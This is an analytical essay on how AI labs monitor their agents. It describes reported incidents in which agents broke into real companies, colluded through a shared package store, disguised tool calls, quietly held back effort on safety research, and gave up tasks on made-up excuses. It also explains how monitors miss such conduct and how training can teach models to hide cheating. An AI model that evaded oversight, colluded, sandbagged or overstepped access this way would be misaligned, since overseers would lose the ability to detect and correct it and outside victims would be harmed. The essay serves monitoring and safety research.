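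The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should include how they have used the model, and expect to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. These duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. A company could argue that they don't extend to a model it keeps for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2, even though it may use such a model for more of its sensitive work than any model it sells.

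On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that monitoring doesn't cover every internal deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. The risk reports already contained this warning, and investors can't tell from it whether the company would catch a quarter of bad actions or nearly all of them.

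## What has monitoring found, and what has it missed?

OpenAI's monitor has mostly found agents working around restrictions to finish a task. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that no real trajectory triggered an alert at the highest severity level, out of tens of millions in the five months up to March 2026. The monitor also raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, but OpenAI has not said how many came from deliberate tests by staff.

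If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, finding no top-level alerts in 20 million trajectories would put the rate of top-level cases that the monitor can recognise below about three in 20 million, at the 95% confidence level. If the monitor recognises only half of all top-level cases, the limit on their total rate is twice as high. OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

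In one of the moderate cases, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised its actions and split the work into small steps so that none would look suspicious by itself. It eventually switched to a method that complied with the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds, so it rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents then became less common but didn't stop.

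OpenAI staff have also described agents that hid commands from monitors, called other copies of the model to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, a user that was apparently an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began to reply with instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. The monitor found this behaviour, but the agent's motive was unclear from the transcript. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some outside readers thought it was trying to make the questions stop.

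By March, OpenAI had seen no evidence that its agents had hidden goals beyond completing their tasks, which is somewhat reassuring. But an agent can do serious damage just by not giving up on a task, and within months this happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has seen

Anthropic reports similar behaviour. Its monitoring pipeline caught Claude Mythos Preview being dishonest, and the model also used its low-level access to running processes to search for users' credentials. In September 2026, Anthropic also published the results of a search through its models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks.

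The search looked for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. In the mild form, a model recognises a rule, comes up with a convenient reason to ignore it, and breaks it. AI classifiers flagged this in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and training stage. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Claude Mythos 5, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

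In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by reasoning that the website or application was only simulated. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The website really was simulated, so nobody lost money. But a model that learns such behavior is acceptable in a simulation may behave the same way when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

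Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents described below. Its regular checks on training environments had caught many of the flawed tasks where the behaviour occurred, and staff had fixed or removed them. However, the company measured how common the behaviour was across models only after one model had reasoned the same way on real systems.

### The objection in the notebook

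In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed their progress through the scores, datasets and written summaries.

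One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the task amounted to designing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, where other agents read it and did the same.

The scores continued to look normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the objection.

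The company had recorded everything it needed to find the problem, but missed it because the scores measured the datasets the agents submitted, and an agent can get good scores by improving old work. Counting the new techniques tried each day or reading a few pages of the notebook would probably have shown the change sooner.

An agent that objects to a task isn't necessarily a problem. If the first agent had told a researcher, Anthropic could have explained the purpose of the work or given it to someone else. Instead it told only the other agents, and the researchers believed the search for new techniques was continuing. Anthropic says the incident didn't breach its safety defences, but it was concerned that agents had held back effort on safety research and that this had spread unnoticed.

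### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's evaluation incidents lasted much longer. The company tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises where the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The company later found a fourth case, and all four exercises came from the same outside partner.

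| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after its own target became unreachable | It tried to abort the task eight times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
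| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them | No |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated back to April. Anthropic had kept the transcripts but had not monitored the runs as they happened. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. Even a simple monitor might have helped in the January case, because an agent that keeps trying to abandon its task is easy to detect and worth investigating.

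The victims didn't report the attacks either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations described in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package automatically removed it within an hour, but Anthropic learned about the attack only from its own transcripts.

Anthropic began searching those transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July it told its evaluation partner and the organisations it could reach. The search took about a day, and if Anthropic had run it every week, it could have found each incident within days.

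A fast search can also give false confidence. Casar asked Anthropic whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents, but there were four.

Zvi uses this episode to challenge Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic argues in part that its monitoring would detect a seriously misbehaving model, yet it noticed that Claude had broken into real companies only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The criticism is fair for evaluations but weaker for everyday use of Claude Code, where Anthropic was already monitoring much more.

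### Would Anthropic's monitors have caught it?

Wider coverage would have caught some of these attacks, but perhaps not the worst one. After the incidents, Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the three cases it had disclosed in July. These included part of its ordinary offline pipeline, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor followed by a filter, and auto mode's classifier.

| Check | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
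|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: share of actions blocked | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the chain of thought | Flags about 50% of actions | Flags about 1% | Flags the incident, because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |
| Offline monitor, without the chain of thought | Not published | Flags about 50% | Flags nothing |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The internal model's actions, by contrast, looked like an ordinary exercise, so the monitor could detect the harm only from the model's own statement acknowledging it.

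A company could therefore run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raises a flag. That would have caught every case in these three transcripts, but three are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere. It would also cost more and raise more false alarms. Anthropic says it will make its offline monitor harder to mislead. In the meantime, it has added another classifier that looks for incidents like these in its internal API traffic.

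The live monitors that Anthropic announced in August reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. This is encouraging but not surprising, because Anthropic built them after learning about the first three incidents.

People at Anthropic made a mistake similar to the offline monitor's. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote.

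Anthropic later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, though it found no sign that Claude had a goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what it did.

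These conclusions still come mainly from Anthropic. By September it had agreed to let METR investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic also isolated its evaluations more strictly and promised to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran them in isolated environments without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

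The agents were highly persistent and looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal package store and discovered they could leave each other messages there. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages. The agents also used flaws in the package store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

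OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to cheat with.

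The attack was easy to see in the agents' reasoning. On finding the message board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI didn't need to read every transcript to notice it. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours, and a monitor that read a random 1% of trajectories as they developed would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one of the first 50. Out of 1,200 agents, it would have included about 12 on average, and almost certainly at least one.

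But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs such as evaluations. So the monitor behind the March results, which had raised no top-level alert in five months, didn't cover the agents that carried out the July attack.

### The warnings OpenAI did receive

OpenAI's ordinary security tools did cover the research systems, and they raised the alarm two weeks before the attack.

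| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the package store to communicate |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
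| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package store, which the agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

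By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. The July repair treated the problem mainly as a set of software flaws. The agents found a new flaw and were back on the internet by 8 July.

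Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a response sooner.

Transcripts from a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack also contained earlier evidence. When OpenAI later searched them, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for going outside its task, which encouraged it to do so again.

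On 20 July, OpenAI learned of its role in the attack. While investigating the previous day's alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack, had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

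### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

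The pause rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but the run continued. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI's plan for broader rules, which would also cover security signals and specify who can stop a run, is at least as important.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI didn't use the two weeks' warning it had on 27 June.

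The monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some tool calls as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. These statements could both be true if the log correctly recorded the command an agent appeared to run, while a different command took effect. A monitor that compared the transcript with the system's own logs would be more likely to detect the mismatch.

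### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. These were too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

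Wijk and colleagues could say little about why OpenAI failed to stop the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They say the official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not check the claims in its technical report. The only account of who saw which warning, and what they decided, therefore comes from OpenAI.

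METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They should also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts first, after a narrower investigation.

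### How the problems came to light

The table compares these cases with two from earlier sections: the agent that deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster, and the OpenAI model that reached the internet during training in September. The times run from the first known harmful or unauthorised act in each case.

| Case | Means of discovery | Time to discovery | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over the package store | Live alert, after the agents had overloaded it | 9 days | Response |
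| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Outside victim, then OpenAI's investigation of a live alert | 9 days for OpenAI to learn of its role | Coverage and response |
| Claude's three intrusions disclosed in July | Later search of logs | Up to about 3 months | Coverage |
| Claude's January intrusion | Later search of logs | About 7 months | Coverage |
| Claude agents hold back effort | Chance, when someone wondered about slow progress | 3 days | Judgement |
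| Claude subagent deletes jobs | Chance, because the damage was visible | Not published | Coverage |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in training | Live alert | Up to 15 minutes | None in monitoring |

Gaps in coverage were the most common failure, and they also caused the contractor-traffic lapse, in which Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months. The activity in these cases was often blatant, and a fairly simple monitor might have caught much of it. This suggests that companies should connect existing monitors to every place where agents run before spending much effort on making them slightly more accurate.

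But better coverage would not fix two of the problems. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack even if it had read the whole transcript. At OpenAI, an alert reached people who understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue.

The list probably makes monitoring look worse than it is. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* points out that detection systems set up in advance were almost never the first to reveal the failures in Anthropic's August report. That is partly because of which cases the company chose to describe. When a monitor catches an agent early and someone stops it, there may be no incident to write about. OpenAI's moderate alerts include successes of this kind, but outsiders have seen only a few examples. The list may also omit failures that no monitor or person has noticed.

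A person was reviewing the September case within 18 minutes, which is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's changes have helped. But the time from alert to review wasn't the problem in June. A useful drill would send on-call staff a realistic alert without warning and record both how quickly they open it and whether they stop the run.

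## What can monitoring not reveal about an agent?

After hundreds of requests for the time, one agent told its user to delete their login keys. Its replies included commands and invented threats, written as though the user were another AI model that might obey them. OpenAI had the full transcript and thought the agent was confused, but some outside readers disagreed. They thought it had realised it was dealing with a simple script and was trying to stop the questions.

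One of the people who wrote OpenAI's account argued that deleting login keys wouldn't have stopped the messages, and that the messages looked like the sample attacks models see when they learn to resist prompt injections. A reader replied that deleting the keys could have worked if the script was using them to connect from another machine. The same OpenAI writer also knew of another agent that had apparently tried to inject instructions into itself, in a way more likely to break a loop.

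The transcript shows what the agent did in only one set of circumstances, so it can't settle the argument. OpenAI could replay the conversation with a command that lets the agent end it. If the agent used the command and the strange messages stopped, the readers would probably be right. If the agent ignored the command and kept writing about login keys, confusion would be the better explanation.

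### Testing an agent's motive

Anthropic ran replays like this on its cyber evaluation incidents, changing either the evidence or the instructions. In one experiment, it told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. In the real run, it had gone on to attack other systems, perhaps partly because it had no accepted way to stop.

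The replays of Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished between two explanations for its attack on a real company. The model might have thought that the company was fake or that it had permission to attack.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
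| A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but signs that the attack was unauthorised made a large one. This fits the model's reasoning, which described the target as a real site that was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. In replays from just before it committed to publishing its malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence, so its stated belief had little to do with its decision. But when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

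Asking a model about its motives is of limited use, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised, but it always conceded that it was not when asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

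Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so they don't rely on its statements about itself. One such tool translates that activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. But the translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

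A single transcript can also make a model look better than it is. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in each stretch of ten actions, the attack would have had about a 50% chance of lasting at least another 120 actions.

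All of this work started from transcripts that someone had already found suspicious. Anthropic worked for weeks on a handful of runs, so no company could do the same for millions of trajectories that its monitor had cleared.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

For everyday monitoring, the chain of thought is usually the best evidence of motive. Monitorability is how well someone can predict a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, splits this into whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored high on both when a model graded their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how models reason by default, and the researchers say it can't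 replace tests on models that deliberately evade a monitor.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) similarly found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The researchers used three kinds of test. The first changed a detail in the prompt, such as a hint, and checked whether the model's reasoning revealed the effect. The second checked whether a monitor could work out how the model had reached its answer, and the third checked whether a monitor could tell if the answer had a particular property, such as being a cheat. Longer reasoning generally revealed more, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using had not materially reduced monitorability.

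In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. The December result came from tests of particular models, so a company can't assume it holds for their successors. A decrease also weakens an argument that one of OpenAI's monitoring staff made in the spring. He expected monitors to catch models planning to evade them, because the models were very monitorable and seemed unable to control their chains of thought.

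A model controls its chain of thought when it changes the content or style on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that a model with this skill can reveal less to a monitor even if nobody has trained it to evade one. The paper warns that people could use the skill to suppress evidence, and that prompting for transparency is not a proven defence against a model that is working against its monitor.

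Readable reasoning can still mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's references to a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor. To see how biased that reasoning was, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, while the original run had clearly reached that judgment about 1% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. A monitor that looks for lies could miss this kind of failure.

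### Why penalising bad thoughts can hide them

If developers penalise a model during training when a monitor finds it planning to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it.

Suppose a model earns one point when its code passes the tests and loses one point when a monitor flags its reasoning. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

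| What the model does | Passes | Flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Cheats behind innocent-looking reasoning | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work, as the developer intended. But hidden cheating gets three times the reward of honest work, so training will favour it if the model ever tries it. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high reward.

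OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training against a monitor can leave the bad behaviour in place while making it harder to detect, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small model called Qwen 7B was rewarded during training for both solving hard maths problems and satisfying a monitor that checked its reasoning for cheating. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a cheating answer.

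The same paper proposes a remedy. If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *O* the output, the conditional mutual information

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty (*H*) about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning can't help a monitor at all. If it is high, the reasoning and the output are closely linked, though a monitor may still fail to understand the link. Adding a reward based on this quantity made the model cheat less and its reasoning more transparent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that deliberate training can improve monitorability, even in models whose reasoning nobody has degraded. Neither result shows that the approach would work on a frontier model with a strong reason to hide something.

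A simpler precaution is to keep the chain of thought away from the grader, the program or model that assigns rewards. The grader then scores only the answer and the actions, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't raise the reward. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, provided its verdict doesn't affect the reward. The developer then has to fix the flawed task or change the training, which is slower than penalising the model.

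Companies don't always manage this separation. Zvi's commentary on Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on the company exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". The separation also doesn't give full protection. The information-theory paper found that reasoning can become obscure even with no training pressure on it. One plausible reason is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if it learns to leave something out of its answers, it may also leave it out of its reasoning.

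Public descriptions of monitoring could add to the problem. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* cites a paper reporting that models trained on documents about monitoring learn to obfuscate their chains of thought.

### Behaviour that leaves little trace

An agent that deliberately underperforms takes no forbidden action. If it finds six of the ten flaws in a safety system when it could have found eight, the transcript looks like competent work that missed four, and it may contain no sign that two of those misses were deliberate. Statistics can help only if the company runs many similar tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, the company would need to compare about 290 tasks in which the agent might hold back with about 290 in which it had no reason to, and it may not know which tasks belong in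 the second group.

When an agent underperforms, its motive can also be ambiguous. Zvi expects companies to catch conscious underperformance over time. He is less confident that they will catch agents that merely lack motivation, and he thinks some agents already do to some extent. Anthropic saw something similar when training Mythos 5. In 18.6% of the episodes it flagged for biased reasoning, the model made up an excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

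Some behaviour appears only under particular conditions, which can be surprisingly minor. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. A company that tested only the immediate reminder would think its instructions worked well.

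In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic says the main danger from behaviour of this kind is that a model will respond harmfully to conditions that happen to coincide with a good opportunity for harm. It expects such coincidences to be rare but possible. Zvi objects that the condition could be the opportunity itself, or the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case the two would coincide by design.

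Harm can also be spread across many agents or sessions. For example, 40 agents might each loosen one safety test slightly over a month, each with a reasonable explanation. A monitor that scores one trajectory at a time might give every change a low suspicion score. To see the pattern, someone would have to list all the changes to the safety tests and read them together. The agents could produce this pattern without coordinating if they are copies of one model and share its bias.

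Data work has the same weakness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts. Suppose an agent labels 10,000 transcripts and normally gets 3% of them wrong. If it chose 100 of its 300 mistakes to make bad behaviour look acceptable, its error rate would still be 3%, so an auditor would have to notice which transcripts it had mislabelled.

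Finally, a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the situation was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. The models might behave better when the stakes are real, or they might repeat the mistake Mythos 5 made on the live internet.

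A model may recognise a test and behave well because of it, which would make its test results look better than its everyday conduct. Monitoring its real work should help, but only if the model can't tell which of that work a monitor reads.

### What silence is worth

If a monitor raises no alarms about a kind of behaviour, a company can calculate how common that behaviour could still be. Let *q* be the true share of bad trajectories and *r* the monitor's recall. The chance of seeing no flags in *N* independent trajectories is (1 − *qr*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Nqr*). This falls to 5% when *Nqr* is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

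*q* < 3 / (*Nr*).

For 10 million trajectories without a flag, the limits are:

| Recall | Highest rate consistent with silence | Bad trajectories that could be among the 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 0% | No limit | Any number |

If a monitor has good recall, meaning it catches most instances of a behaviour, then an absence of alerts over millions of trajectories is strong evidence that the behaviour is rare. If recall is near zero, the absence of alerts is worthless as evidence, and collecting more trajectories doesn't help. Recall has to be estimated for the behaviour in question, and a catch rate from synthetic attacks may overstate it.

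For a hidden tendency, it may be more useful to ask how much silence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has such a tendency, and a probability *m* that monitoring would miss it over the whole period. If a harmless model never causes a confirmed alarm, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(hidden tendency, given silence) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Starting from a 5% probability, which is only an example, the results are:

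| Chance that monitoring would miss the tendency | Probability after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

If a monitor would miss a tendency 30% of the time, finding no sign of it cuts the probability that the agent has it by about two thirds, but if the monitor would miss it 90% of the time, the probability barely changes.

A second year without a detection may add little evidence. If the chances of detection in the two years were independent, a 30% miss rate would lower the probability that the model has the tendency to about 0.5%. But if the monitor missed the tendency in the first year because the model never writes about it, the monitor will probably miss it again, and the probability stays near 1.6%. A different kind of check, such as an interpretability test or an audit of finished work, would be more informative than another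 year of the same monitoring.

### Could current models hide a dangerous goal?

The right value of *m* depends on how good models are at concealment. Anthropic's argument that its models are low-risk relies heavily on the claim that they are not very capable of acting on misaligned aims without its safeguards detecting it. As Zvi summarises the evidence in the August report, the models are bad at the skills they would need: doing complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping particular topics out of the chain of thought, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to act.

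Anthropic also argues from experience. In April, it said that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide a coherent misaligned goal during heavy use, so if one had been pursuing such a goal, there should have been warning signs. Anthropic had seen none, and it took this as evidence that its way of developing models tends not to produce dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than those between earlier releases.

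Because the models are used so much, this is a strong argument against a goal that affects everything a model does. Suppose such a model revealed its goal in one transcript in a million. At 50 million transcripts a week, the low estimate for Anthropic's main platform, about 50 would reveal it. Even if each of those had only a 10% chance of reaching someone who understood it, the company would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one that week.

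The argument is much weaker for a goal that matters only in rare conditions. If those conditions arose in 50 transcripts a week and the model slipped in them at the same rate, about one in a million, the company would wait about 20,000 weeks for a slip. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was likewise more reassured about long, concealed schemes than about one-off actions.

Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could also do nothing suspicious for months to avoid getting caught. The lack of warning signs would then not show that the model was safe. Anthropic considers such behavior very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect clumsier attempts at hiding to have come first. That is reasonable if models improve gradually, since a model that is fairly good at hiding should sometimes fail, but it is less reassuring after a large jump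 in capability.

Zvi replies that most of the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and do badly on purpose. Its low score would look the same as a lack of ability. He still thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now, and the interpretability results reassure him somewhat, but he expects the claim to become less true over time. According to Zvi, the August report itself says that Anthropic is concerned it may be wrong about covert capabilities, and that if it is wrong, many of its other claims would fail.

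This circularity is a serious problem, but companies can partly get around it. A company could train a copy of the model to do as well as possible on tests of concealment. A model that had been deliberately underperforming would have to continue even as training rewarded it for success, which is harder than failing a test once. Outside tests also help, because a developer can't have tuned its model to them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it drew on preliminary results from several of its own unreleased evaluations. However, a model might still recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is unfamiliar.

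Someone who mostly accepts Anthropic's argument can include this doubt in the earlier calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is bad at hiding, in which case monitoring would miss a dangerous tendency 30% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is good at hiding, in which case monitoring would miss it 90% of the time. The average miss rate is 42%, so if monitoring finds nothing, the probability that the model has a dangerous tendency falls from 5% to about 2.2%. If the model does have one that monitoring missed, the chance that it is good at hiding rises from 20% to 43%, because monitoring would probably have caught a model that was bad at it.
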